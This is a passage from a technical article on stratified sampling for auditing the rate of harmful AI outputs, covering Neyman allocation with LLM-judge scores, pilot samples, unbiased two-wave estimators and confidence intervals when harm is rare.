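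The worst designs were no better than a simple random sample, and the best saved up to half of the labels. More strata always helped when the true spreads were known, but when a pilot was used to estimate them, too many strata wasted labels because each one needed its own pilot sample. Planning from a pilot still beat equal allocation. When the score bands all contain the same number of comments, equal allocation is also proportional allocation, so this is some evidence that Neyman's rule adds to the benefit of stratifying when the outcome is rare.

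Bands containing equal numbers of comments also worked better than bands covering equal ranges of scores. Equal-sized bands performed poorly in an earlier section's example, but it used only four bands and proportional allocation. With many bands and Neyman's rule, the most suspicious comments are in a separate, narrow band that receives extra labels.

Wei and colleagues then looked for personal attacks among comments that moderators had left up in six Reddit communities, using a classifier trained on a different community. For each community they labelled 400 comments, 50 from each of eight score bands, and calculated how many labels a full study would need. The table shows four of the six communities.

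| Community | Estimated share of attacks | Labels, simple random sample | Labels, stratified | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 26% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 42% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 34% |

Savings in the other two communities were 30% and 33%. All of these savings are rough projections, because nobody labelled the remaining comments. In r/legaladvice, only six of the 400 labelled comments were attacks (an estimated share of 1.5%), which is very little evidence about how the spread differs between eight bands.

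These savings are smaller than in the example log, where the stratified design with Neyman allocation needs about 80% fewer labels than a simple random sample without a judge. But Wei and colleagues sampled only comments that the filter or the moderators had passed, so the unflagged part of the example log is a fairer comparison. Stratifying that part by topic and using Neyman allocation would save 35% of the labels, which is within the range they found.

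Their keyword filter was also much cruder than an LLM judge. Many of the comments the filter missed were probably easy for a trained classifier to recognise. The harmful outputs that a strong judge misses may be hard for any second classifier to find. If so, dividing the unflagged outputs by score would help less.

### What a decisive test would look like

Few published tests cover rare harmful outputs from AI systems. The outcome is not rare in the essays, the R-Judge conversations or the preference data. It is rare in CivilComments and Reddit, but people wrote those comments. Hu and colleagues studied rare harm in AI responses, but they did not compare sampling plans, and their prompts were not ordinary traffic. The evidence for a large gain from Neyman's rule in harm audits therefore comes mostly from the formula, with a few supporting results from similar problems.

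A decisive test would use AI outputs from ordinary traffic, with a harm rate of a few percent or less. People would have to label every output, including the unflagged ones, because the gain depends on how much harm the judge misses. A set of 10,000 outputs with the same make-up as the example log would contain about 449 harmful outputs, 69 of them unflagged. Labelling all 10,000 would be expensive but would only be needed once.

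Researchers could then draw thousands of samples of, for example, 500 labels and compare these plans:

1. A simple random sample with human labels alone.
2. The same sample with the judge's verdicts at the best weight.
3. Strata by topic and verdict with proportional allocation.
4. The same strata with Neyman allocation and the true spreads.
5. The same strata with Neyman allocation and spreads that an auditor could realistically estimate, counting any pilot labels towards the 500.

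The difference between the third and fourth plans is the most that Neyman's rule can add, and the difference between the fourth and fifth is how much is lost by not knowing the spreads. The test should include a strong judge and a weak one, and its results should include the size of each plan's errors and how often its confidence interval contains the true rate.

A smaller study could answer part of the question without labelling a whole log, because the gain formula needs only the size and standard deviation of each stratum. In the example log, a random sample of 3,400 unflagged outputs would contain about 25 harmful ones. The estimated harmful share would then have a standard error of about 20% of its value, and the estimated standard deviation would have one of about 10%. With a few hundred more labels from the flagged outputs, the study could calculate the gain for strata based on the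 verdict.

Organisations that have already audited their logs with random samples may have this information. For each stratum, they would need to publish only the numbers of outputs, human labels and harmful labels. Other auditors could then calculate what Neyman's rule would have saved.

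## Estimating the spread in each stratum from scores, past audits and pilots

Neyman's rule uses the standard deviation in each stratum, which an auditor can't calculate before labelling begins but can estimate from the judge's scores, past audits or a first batch of labels. A poor estimate makes the audit less precise but does not bias it, provided that every stratum gets some labels and the auditor fixes each stratum's number of labels (its *quota*) before seeing any of them.

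### Judge scores

Suppose the judge gives each output a score $s_i$, meant as the probability that the output is harmful. Fisch and colleagues proposed estimating the spread in a stratum from such scores. Liu and colleagues adapted the idea and call the result the *working variance*:

$$v_h = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{i \in h} s_i(1-s_i) + \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{i \in h}\left(s_i-\bar s_h\right)^2.$$

The first term is the uncertainty about each output, and the second is the variation in scores between outputs. The quota is proportional to $N_h\sqrt{v_h}$. For yes-or-no labels the two terms add up to $\bar s_h(1-\bar s_h)$, so only the average score $\bar s_h$ matters. Suppose 3% of the outputs in the unflagged part of topic B are harmful. If their scores average 3%, the estimated spread is right even if the scores don't distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones. If the scores average 0.3%, the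 estimated spread is about a third of the true value.

Liu and colleagues tested this rule on the 19 question-answering systems in AttributedQA, with ten score bands and 250 labels per system. Compared with proportional allocation, the rule reduced expected squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, and increased it for six, by up to 71.7%. On HelpSteer3, the error fell by 3% with one judge and 7% with the other. On the other preference data, the change ranged from a 0.4% decrease to a 3.9% increase.

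The 71.7% increase came from the system described earlier, in which overconfident scores cut the top band's quota from 25 labels to 5. Both that system and the one with the second-largest increase, 51.3%, had used the automatic scorer to choose among candidate answers. Choosing answers for their high scores probably also selects those whose high scores are wrong. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is a reason for caution when a developer has already used the judge to train or filter the audited model.

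They tested overconfidence directly by pushing all the scores towards 0 or 1, so that 0.80, for example, became 0.94. This raised the error in 26 of 27 tests. Pulling the scores towards the middle, so that 0.80 became 0.67, lowered the error in 20 of the 27.

In the example log, one of these two changes is worse than the other. Suppose every output's score at first equals the true harmful share in its stratum.

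| Scores used for planning | Topic A, flagged | Topic A, unflagged | Topic B, flagged | Topic B, unflagged | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate | 178 | 378 | 102 | 342 | 0.284 points |
| Pulled towards the middle | 76 | 624 | 40 | 260 | 0.331 points |
| Pushed towards 0 or 1 | 397 | 64 | 305 | 234 | 0.479 points |
| None (proportional) | 40 | 760 | 20 | 180 | 0.417 points |

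Underconfident scores reduce the gain, but overconfident scores turn it into a loss because they leave only 64 labels for the 76,000 unflagged outputs in topic A.

### Past audits

Labels from an earlier audit measure the spread directly. They remain useful after changes that would invalidate a correction based on old error rates. For example, if topic B grows from 20% to 50% of the log while the harm rate and judging errors within each topic stay the same, the spread in each stratum also stays the same. Only the stratum sizes change, and the auditor knows the new sizes.

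If harm instead falls to 1% of the log, the old spreads are wrong. For instance, the harmful share of flagged outputs in topic A drops from 80% to 46%. Allocating by the old spreads still works well, though. With 1,000 labels, it would give a standard error of 0.146 percentage points, compared with 0.136 for the new spreads and 0.257 for proportional allocation. It is much safer to use outdated labels to plan an audit than to correct its result.

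A new judge is a more serious change because it moves outputs between strata. An auditor who kept the old labelled outputs can have the new judge grade them and recalculate the spreads, weighting each label by the inverse of its inclusion probability. This doesn't work when the audited model changes. Fiedler found that one judge was far worse at grading one model's answers than another model's, so a new model could change the spreads too.

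Past labels may also be too few. An earlier audit with 378 labels from the unflagged part of topic A would have a 47% chance of finding no harmful outputs there, in which case the estimated spread would be zero. One safeguard is to add one imaginary harmful label and one imaginary harmless label to every stratum before calculating its harmful share. Zero harmful outputs out of 378 then becomes 1 out of 380, and the estimated standard deviation is 0.051, close to the true 0.045.

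If people have labelled every item in an old log, the auditor can compare plans by *replay*, drawing thousands of samples from the log under each plan, as researchers do with fully labelled datasets. Liu and colleagues advise matching the judge, the labelling procedure and the budget to the coming audit as closely as possible. The gain from a plan can depend on the budget. With one judge on HelpSteer3, the gain from score-based quotas was 7.1% when people labelled a quarter of the items but 2.6% when they labelled 5%.

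They also advise choosing a plan on one part of the old data and measuring its performance on another, since a plan tuned to a set of labels will look too good on that set. When a past audit labelled only a sample, as most did, the auditor can put the estimated spreads into the variance formula for each plan instead of simulating the plan. Nobody has shown how reliably a plan chosen this way carries over to a new log.

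### Pilots

Without past labels, an auditor can spend part of the budget on a *pilot*, in which people label a small random sample from every stratum. The auditor estimates the spreads from those labels, divides the remaining budget according to Neyman's rule, and draws a second sample from the unlabelled outputs.

When harm is rare, a small pilot provides little information about the spread in the largest strata. Suppose the auditor of the example log uses 200 of the 1,000 labels for a proportional pilot, which gives the four strata 8, 152, 4 and 36 labels. About 74% of such pilots would contain no harmful output from the unflagged part of topic A, and 33% would contain none from the unflagged part of topic B. In roughly nine out of ten pilots, at least one stratum's labels would all be the same, so its estimated spread would be zero.

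In about a quarter of pilots, auditors would find no harm in either unflagged stratum. Suppose that in one such pilot they find 6 harmful outputs among the 8 flagged ones in topic A and 1 among the 4 flagged ones in topic B. The table shows the total quotas from both waves under several ways of using these results. The standard errors are calculated as if those quotas had been fixed in advance.

| How the auditor uses the pilot | Topic A, flagged | Topic A, unflagged | Topic B, flagged | Topic B, unflagged | Standard error |
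|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Takes the observed shares as true | 541 | 152 | 271 | 36 | 0.588 points |
| Adds one label of each kind per stratum | 156 | 519 | 80 | 245 | 0.296 points |
| Takes the middle of each spread's 95% range | 130 | 558 | 56 | 256 | 0.304 points |
| Ignores it (proportional) | 40 | 760 | 20 | 180 | 0.417 points |

If the auditor uses the pilot's spread estimates without adjustment, the whole second wave of audits goes to flagged outputs, and the estimated harmful-output rate is much less accurate than under proportional allocation. Either adjustment avoids this.

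The method in the third row is adapted from *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026), which studies experiments that compare a treatment with a control. Yamin calculates a confidence range for each group's standard deviation and chooses the division of the sample with the smallest worst-case loss over those ranges. For two groups, this is the same as applying Neyman's rule to the middle of each range. In the unflagged part of topic B, finding no harm in 36 labels gives a range from 0 to about 0.30, and the middle, 0.15, is close to the true value of 0.17.

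In simulations based on four field experiments, Yamin found that taking the spreads estimated from a pilot of 30 observations at face value gave an infinite average loss in six of nine settings. This is because the estimated spread in a group is occasionally zero, and that group then gets no further observations. The average loss from Yamin's own rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points above that of the default division, which ignores the pilot. With a pilot of 500 in a stratified design, the rule captured 47% of the possible gain, compared with 31% for the face-value method.

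A small pilot can make Neyman's rule worse than an equal split even when none of the estimated spreads is zero. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, compared these methods on two groups with normally distributed outcomes. With a pilot of 20, Neyman's rule was worse whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range was 0.81 to 1.23. They also examined ten completed experiments and found that the groups often had similar spreads, so the rule would probably not have helped.

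The spreads in the example log differ by a factor of ten, far outside those ranges, so unequal quotas can help much more there. But rare harm, which makes good quotas more valuable, also makes them harder to find with a pilot. Cai and Rafi also show that pilots need to be larger when outcomes have high *kurtosis*, which means that rare extreme values account for much of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while labels that are harmful 3% of the time have a kurtosis of about 31, and labels that are harmful 0.2% of the time have one of about 500.

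Yamin suggests a pilot of about $n^{2/3}$ observations out of a total budget of $n$, or 100 out of 1,000. This size is meant to limit the worst case in an experiment, and it is too small for the unflagged strata here. If the auditor split 100 pilot labels equally among the strata, the unflagged part of topic A would get 25, and there would be a 5% chance that those 25 included a harmful output.

### Using the pilot labels in the estimate

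Averaging the labels from both waves within each stratum can bias the estimate, because the pilot's results affect how many second-wave labels the stratum gets and therefore how much weight the pilot labels have in the average.

Suppose the auditor labels a pilot of 36 unflagged outputs from topic B, then labels 14 more if none is harmful and 314 more otherwise. The pilot makes up 72% of the stratum's labels if it contains no harmful outputs, but only about 10% if it contains any. Low pilot results therefore get more weight than high ones, and the average estimate for the stratum is 2.4% instead of the true 3%. This lowers the estimated harm rate of the whole log by 0.11 percentage points on average.

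Liu and colleagues compared three estimators for the two waves. In stratum $h$, the pilot has $m_h$ labels with average $\bar y_{1h}$, and the second wave has $q_h$ labels with average $\bar y_{2h}$.

- *Pooling* averages all the labels equally: $P_h = (m_h\bar y_{1h} + q_h\bar y_{2h})/(m_h+q_h)$.
- *Completion* lets the pilot outputs represent only themselves and the second wave represent the rest of the stratum: $C_h = [m_h\bar y_{1h} + (N_h-m_h)\bar y_{2h}]/N_h$.
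- *Composite* mixes the pilot average with Completion, using a weight $k_h$ chosen before anyone labels the pilot: $B_h = k_h\bar y_{1h} + (1-k_h)C_h$.

Completion and Composite are unbiased even if the second-wave quotas depend on the pilot. In the stratum above, suppose people find 2 harmful outputs among the 36 in the pilot and 8 among the next 314. Pooling gives 2.86%, Completion 2.55% and Composite 3.15%. Composite gives the pilot's rate a weight of about 0.2 because the pilot's 36 labels are a fifth of the 180 that proportional allocation would give the stratum. With this weight, Composite equals the ordinary average whenever the second wave is proportional.

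Completion wastes most of the pilot. In a large log, 200 pilot outputs represent almost nothing beyond themselves, so a budget of 1,000 labels gives an estimate about as precise as 800 labels would. The GLIDE library's tutorial *Cost estimates available* treats pilot labels the same way, giving them an inclusion probability of 1. In its simulated example, 150 of the 575 human labels come from the pilot, but they represent only 3% of the conversations in the estimate.

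On the AttributedQA systems, Liu and colleagues used 50 of the 250 labels as a proportional pilot. They then allocated the other 200 according to the square root of the spread of the pilot's residuals, using the square root to moderate the differences. Compared with a one-wave proportional sample, these *learned quotas* reduced the error for 14 of the 19 systems with Pooling, one with Composite and none with Completion. Pooling did best because its variance was lower, even though its bias reached 1.83 percentage points for one system.

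They also tried allocating the last 200 labels among the strata using only the judge's scores. With Pooling, these *score-only quotas* beat the learned quotas on all 19 systems and proportional allocation on 17. The quotas don't depend on the pilot's labels, so Pooling is unbiased here and an auditor could draw the whole sample at once.

In the earlier test, where the scores determined the allocation of all 250 labels, the error rose for six systems, by up to 71.7%. When 50 labels were allocated proportionally and the scores determined the rest, the error rose for only two systems, by at most 25%, and the largest reduction was still about 50%. The proportional labels ensured that every score band was sampled, and the systems with informative scores lost almost none of their error reduction.

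Averaging the learned and score-only quotas equally did even better, beating score-only quotas on 17 of the 19 systems with a median reduction in error of about 7%. Averaging the learned quotas with proportional ones beat score-only quotas on only eight systems. But on preference data, the mixture of learned and score-only quotas won only one of eight tests. This mixture also depends on Pooling, which makes the estimate biased, so the usual confidence intervals contain the true rate too rarely.

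That bias is harder to accept in a harm audit than in a ranking of question-answering systems. When harm is rare, a pilot that finds none usually leads to fewer further labels, so the bias tends to make the model look safer than it is.

### Choosing individual outputs

Active sampling, also called *active statistical inference*, selects outputs more often when the judge is uncertain about them, instead of setting quotas for strata. An output that the judge confidently gets wrong can distort the estimate. If the judge missed a harmful output in the example log and that output had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, drawing it would add one percentage point to the estimate, because it would represent 1,000 outputs. Under Neyman allocation with four strata, no single label adds more than about 0.2 points.

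*Robust sampling* reduces this danger by using a pilot to decide how far to move the selection chances from uncertainty-based towards equal. Liu and colleagues found that it beat equal chances on 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems when everything else stayed the same. But it beat proportional sampling from ten score bands on only four systems, while GLIDE's version of active inference beat proportional sampling on seven. Part of robust sampling's disadvantage may come from its estimator, which always applied the full correction for the judge's errors. The method also controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded the budget in about 48% of runs.

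In most versions of the test that used human labels without a correction, selecting individual answers by uncertainty within the score bands, with proportional quotas, changed the error by −5% to +1%. Uncertainty about individual outputs adds little once the strata separate them by score.

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* fits a smooth curve from uncertainty to selection chance, so a bad score for one output has less influence. A more common safeguard is to average uncertainty-based chances equally with uniform ones. OPAL was tested on 19,596 chest X-rays, estimating how the odds of an enlarged heart differed between patients under and over 40. It beat the equal average, and matching its precision with randomly chosen labels and no predictions would have taken nearly three times as many labels. The test does not show which method is best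 for a harm audit, because a third of the patients had the condition and stratified sampling was not among the methods compared.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, first tried selecting individual test questions and found it no better than simple random sampling. They then turned to strata. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the variation in the meaning of its answers places the question in one of five strata. The quotas follow

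$$n_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+\delta\right),$$

where $p_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, and $\delta$ is an offset of 0.75. On MMLU-Redux, a test of academic knowledge, they compared several allocations at five budgets. The figures are averages relative to the squared error of a simple random sample.

| Allocation among the same five strata | Squared error |
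|---|---:|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Neyman, estimated from the smaller model | 83.7% |
| Neyman, with the true spreads | 82.8% |

The estimated spreads gave nearly all of the possible gain. At one budget they appeared to beat the true spreads, which must be chance. Across four benchmarks, the method needed on average 22.9% fewer labels than simple random sampling for the same precision. These benchmarks had answers that a program could check, and wrong answers were not especially rare.

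The offset sets a minimum sampling rate for every stratum. The square root is never more than 0.5, so with an offset of 0.75 the sampling rate in one stratum can be at most 1.67 times that in another. This is too cautious for the example log. Even with the true spreads, the standard error would be 0.374 points, compared with 0.295 for an offset of 0.05. If the auditor wrongly guessed a spread of zero for the unflagged part of topic B, the smaller offset would still give that stratum 82 labels, and the standard error would be 0.395 points, slightly better than with proportional allocation.

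### A rule for planning the quotas

For a first audit with a new judge, the evidence favours setting all the quotas before labelling starts and moving only part of the way towards Neyman allocation:

1. Calculate the proportional quotas.
2. Choose a plausible harmful share for each stratum, from past labels if there are any and otherwise from the average score. If the sources disagree about an unflagged stratum, use the higher share.
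3. Apply Neyman's rule to these guesses and average the result with the proportional quotas.
4. Raise any quota below 50 to 50 and take the extra labels from the other strata.

Even crude guesses reduce the variance in the example log. Suppose an auditor without scores or past labels assumes that half of the flagged outputs and 1% of the unflagged ones are harmful, whatever the topic. The rule then gives quotas of 101, 686, 50 and 163. The standard error is 0.342 points, which achieves about 61% of the possible reduction in variance relative to proportional allocation. Averaging a plan's quotas with the proportional quotas also protects against overconfident scores. It would lower the standard error of the earlier plan from 0.479 points to 0.301.

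Liu and colleagues recommend staying with proportional allocation when there are no relevant past labels. That is sensible for preference data, where the spreads are similar across strata. In a harm audit, even before any labelling, the auditor can usually expect harm labels to vary much more among flagged outputs than among unflagged ones. If there is no reason to expect this, for example because the judge is known to miss a lot of harm, proportional allocation is the better choice.

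After the first audit, its labels can replace the guesses, and the next audit can move closer to full Neyman allocation. A pilot is harder to justify because finding an average of five harmful outputs in each unflagged part would take about 170 labels for topic B and 2,500 for topic A, more than the whole budget. An auditor with many thousands of labels could run one, and should then use Composite or Completion so that the pilot's results cannot bias the reported rate.

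## Confidence intervals when harmful outputs are rare

The usual confidence interval uses the sample to estimate how much the labels vary in each stratum. When harm is rare, the sample from a large stratum often contains no harmful outputs. That stratum's estimated variance is then zero, as if the whole stratum were known to be harmless, and the interval is too narrow.

### The normal interval

The true variance of the stratified human mean depends on the spread in each stratum, which the auditor has to estimate from the sample. If $\hat p_h$ is the harmful share among the $n_h$ labels in stratum $h$, the estimated variance is

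$$\hat V = \sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h-1},$$

and the 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat V}.$$

Dividing by $n_h-1$ instead of $n_h$ makes the variance estimate unbiased. The factor is 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (2023) calls the resulting interval the classic Wald interval. With the difference estimator, the sample variance of the residuals replaces $\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)\,n_h/(n_h-1)$.

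The bracketed term is the finite-population correction, which applies when the target is the harmful-output rate in the log itself. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* points out that an interval meant for a larger population can be too wide for a fixed set of items, especially when people have labelled much of the set.

Suppose an audit of the example log uses the Neyman quotas and finds the following.

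| Stratum | Labels | Harmful labels | Observed share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Topic A, flagged | 178 | 142 | 79.8% |
| Topic A, unflagged | 378 | 0 | 0% |
| Topic B, flagged | 102 | 31 | 30.4% |
| Topic B, unflagged | 342 | 10 | 2.9% |

The estimated rate is 4.33%, with a reported standard error of 0.22 points and an interval from 3.89% to 4.76%. The interval contains the true rate of 4.49%, but the reported standard error is smaller than the true one, which is 0.284 points.

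### What a zero count does

A zero count in the unflagged part of topic A has a 47% chance, so this audit was not unusual. The next table shows how the result changes with that count when the other three strata have their expected counts.

| Harmful labels in topic A, unflagged | Share of audits | Estimate | Reported standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 47% | 4.34% | 0.22 points |
| 1 | 36% | 4.54% | 0.30 points |
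| 2 | 13% | 4.74% | 0.36 points |
| 3 or more | 4% | 4.94% or more | 0.41 points or more |

The estimate and the standard error are low in the same audits. When the sample misses the harm in topic A, the interval is centred too low and is too short to reach the true rate. An approximate calculation over all possible counts shows that about 93% of repeated audits would produce an interval containing the true rate. This percentage, called the *coverage*, is about 87% among audits with a zero count.

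The normal interval lies entirely below the true rate in about 6% of audits, although a 95% interval should do this only 2.5% of the time. It lies entirely above the true rate in less than 1% of audits. An auditor using this interval is therefore much more likely to understate the harmful-output rate than to overstate it.

The problem is worse in a log with very little harm. If 0.1% of outputs were harmful, a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain no harmful outputs 37% of the time. The estimate would then be 0%, with an interval from 0% to 0%.

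### Why an unbiased variance estimate is not enough

The estimated variance in the example is right on average, but it is too small in the 47% of audits with a zero count and too large in most of the others. Each audit's interval is based only on that audit's estimate, so very wide intervals in a few audits do not correct the intervals that are too narrow in many others.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on the 19 question-answering systems in AttributedQA. They set the quotas from a pilot and used the Composite estimator. Both the estimator and its variance estimate were unbiased. With 250 labels per system, nominal 95% intervals had coverage of only 85.0% to 93.0%, depending on the system.

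They then kept every estimate the same but replaced its estimated variance with a reference value calculated from the complete human labels. Coverage rose to between 94.0% and 95.2%, so the unstable variance estimates had caused most of the shortfall. The mean of those variance estimates was within 1% of the reference value, but the median was only 55% to 75% of it, and in 27% to 46% of the simulated audits the estimate was less than half the reference value.

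Simply averaging the labels from both waves has this problem and also introduces bias. Coverage with this method ranged from 75.2% to 91.2%. Using the reference variance raised coverage to between 86.8% and 95.1%, and also subtracting the measured bias brought it to about 95% for every system.

Fixed quotas do not guarantee good coverage either. With 100 labels per system and quotas set from the judge's scores, coverage was 85.5% for the system whose top band got too few labels because its scores were overconfident. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which also uses model predictions to choose what people label, reports severe undercoverage on the ULB dataset and links it to how hard rare events are to estimate with limited labels.

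### Bounds for a single stratum

An auditor who finds no harmful outputs can still limit how many there might be. The *exact* upper bound is the largest harmful share that would leave at least a 5% chance of a count this low. For a zero count among $n$ labels, it is the value $u$ that solves

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 378 labels, $u$ is 0.79%. The unflagged part of topic A makes up 76% of the log, so it could contribute up to 0.60 percentage points to the harm rate. Its true contribution is 0.15 points, but the normal interval is computed as if it were zero. Lowering the upper bound on this contribution to 0.10 points would require about 2,280 labels with no harmful outputs.

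If the count of harmful outputs is not zero, the upper bound is the harmful share at which a count that low or lower would occur with 5% probability. The two-sided 95% interval, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses 2.5% on each side. Its upper limit for the unflagged part of topic A is 0.97%.

The *Wilson score interval* is an approximate alternative. The normal interval calculates the standard error at the observed share, which gives zero for a zero count. Wilson's method tests each possible share using the standard error that this share would imply, and it keeps those that are compatible with the data. With $z = 1.96$, the limits are

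$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For a zero count among 378 labels, the interval is 0% to 1.01%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. At 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals came close to their stated coverage even in small samples, while exact intervals were wider than necessary. The true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so few of the evaluations involved rare events.

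*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) examines much lower rates. For an event with a probability of one in a million, it calculated coverage for samples of 15 million to 20.5 million, which would contain about 15 to 20 events on average. Coverage was 92% to 95% for normal intervals, 94% to 96% for Wilson intervals and 95% to 97% for exact intervals. The margin of error was still about half the rate. The relative margin of error therefore depends on the number of harmful outputs in the sample, even when the sample contains millions of harmless ones.

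The exact interval is the safe choice for a single stratum when the auditor must guarantee at least 95% coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) confirms that it gives this guarantee for rare events but is wider than the normal and Wilson intervals.

### Combining the bounds across strata

The harm rate of the log depends on all four strata, so the auditor has to combine their intervals. The only method here with a guarantee is to calculate an exact interval for each stratum, with a 1.25% chance of missing the true rate, and add up the weighted limits. The chance that any of the four intervals misses is then at most 5%. For the audit above, the result is 3.4% to 6.4%, which is more than three times as wide as the normal interval because it allows for every stratum being at its worst limit at once, which is very unlikely.

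A less cautious method adds the squares of the distances instead. If $l_h$ and $u_h$ are the 95% Wilson limits for stratum $h$, the limits for the log are

$$L = \hat\theta - \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2(\hat p_h-l_h)^2}, \qquad U = \hat\theta + \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2(u_h-\hat p_h)^2}.$$

The formula combines the strata's errors as independent errors, so it would give the ordinary normal interval for the log if every stratum had a normal interval. With Wilson limits, a stratum with no harmful labels adds nothing to the interval's width below the estimate but still adds to its width above. In the audit above, the upper distances are 0.21, 0.76, 0.19 and 0.43 points, which combine to 0.92. The interval is 3.9% to 5.2%.

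This method's coverage isn't guaranteed, so the auditor should check it by simulation. If only an upper limit is needed, the auditor can also split the 5% error probability equally between two bounds, a normal bound for the other three strata and an exact bound for the unflagged part of topic A. Each bound then has a 2.5% chance of being too low, and together they give an upper limit of 5.5% on the harmful-output rate.

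### Bayesian estimates and their priors

A *Bayesian* interval starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes which harmful shares are plausible before labelling, and updates it with the labels. For yes-or-no labels, the convenient choice is a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which act like $a$ imaginary harmful labels and $b$ imaginary harmless ones. If people find $x_h$ harmful outputs among $n_h$, the updated distribution is

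$$p_h \sim \text{Beta}(a+x_h,\; b+n_h-x_h).$$

To get an interval for the log, the auditor draws a share for each stratum from its updated distribution, sums the shares weighted by $W_h$, and repeats this many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of these sums. With one imaginary label of each kind per stratum, the interval for the audit above is about 4.0% to 5.2%, close to the combined Wilson limits.

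When auditors find no harmful outputs, the prior largely determines the upper bound. The table shows the 95% upper bound for the unflagged part of topic A under three priors.

| Imaginary labels of each kind | Upper bound for the stratum | Contribution to the log's rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.79% | 0.60 points |
| 1/2 | 0.51% | 0.38 points |
| 1/4 | 0.32% | 0.24 points |

The first bound is almost the same as the exact one. The last is risky because, if the true share were 0.5%, about 15% of audits would find no harmful outputs in the stratum, and the bound of 0.32% would then be too low.

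Adding a full imaginary label to each stratum causes a different problem when there are many strata. Suppose the auditor divided the unflagged part of topic A into ten strata with about 38 labels each and found no harm. The prior would raise the estimated harmful share in each stratum to 2.5%, which would add 1.9 percentage points to the log's estimated harm rate.

Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, faced this problem at Facebook when estimating how much of the content left up by automatic filters broke the rules. For some policies the share was between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and on many days the human labels included no violations. They divided the content into $K$ bands by classifier score and set $a = b = 1/K$, so that the total number of imaginary labels did not grow with the number of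 bands. They used the same prior for hundreds of policies because a model tuned separately for each policy every day would have been harder to trust.

Their tests also show where such a prior fails. For a policy with a violation rate of 3 in 10,000, the Bayesian upper limits were about as reliable as intended with more than 20,000 labels. For a policy with a rate of 26 in 10,000, the limits still fell below the true rate too often at 30,000 labels and became reliable only at 50,000. Torabi and colleagues note that the violation rate varied much more between scores for the second policy.

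### Why the bootstrap does not help

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the labels the auditor already has. Recalculating the estimate for each new sample shows how much it varies. The bootstrap is popular for small samples because it does not assume a normal distribution.

Bootstrapping does not help when the audit finds no harmful outputs in a stratum. Resampling 378 harmless labels produces only harmless labels, so the bootstrap variance for that stratum is also zero. For the audit above, bootstrapping within each stratum would give nearly the same interval as the normal formula.

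In the tests at Facebook, bootstrap upper limits for the rarer policy were far too low with 20,000 labels or fewer. For the other policy, the bootstrap needed at least 100,000 labels, twice as many as the Bayesian methods. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many kinds of small evaluation and found bootstrap intervals too narrow nearly everywhere. He advises against them for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate. His software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

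### Minimum counts and merged strata

Merad and colleagues recommend the bootstrap when a stratum has fewer than fifty labels, their suggested minimum. Their tests used outcomes that occurred about half the time, and the main simulation had a true rate of 55% and 500 labels. At such rates, fifty labels include about 25 of each outcome.

Fifty labels provide much less information when harmful outputs are rare. They would include no harmful outputs 90% of the time in the unflagged part of topic A, and 22% of the time in the unflagged part of topic B, where 3% of outputs are harmful. The bootstrap would not help with such a sample from either topic.

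A better rule is to require a minimum number of expected harmful labels. Dobi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion at Pinterest, where the number of violations in the sample limits what they can measure for rarely violated policies. But meeting such a minimum can take many labels. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful output in the unflagged part of topic A, the auditor would need about 1,500 labels there, more than the whole budget. Even with proportional allocation, which puts 760 labels in that stratum, the auditor would find none 22% of the time.

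The auditor can make a zero count less likely by merging the two unflagged strata before the draw. Neyman's rule then gives the merged stratum 762 labels, which would include between five and six harmful outputs on average, and the chance of a zero count falls from 47% to 0.4%. The true standard error rises from 0.284 to 0.334 percentage points because the auditor can no longer sample topic B more heavily, and offsetting that increase would take 38% more labels. This loss of precision is reasonable if the report has to use the normal interval, but keeping the strata separate is better if the auditor can use combined Wilson limits.

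The auditor should not pool the labels from these strata with equal weight after the draw, because the Neyman quotas sample topic B's unflagged outputs nearly four times as heavily as topic A's.

Auditors can also combine logs from several periods. Pinterest pools its daily samples into weekly ones when violations are very rare, and Facebook used windows of up to 30 days. The pooled estimate covers the whole period, so it could miss a short rise in harm.

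### Simulating coverage before the audit

An auditor can find out how well an interval is likely to work before people label anything:

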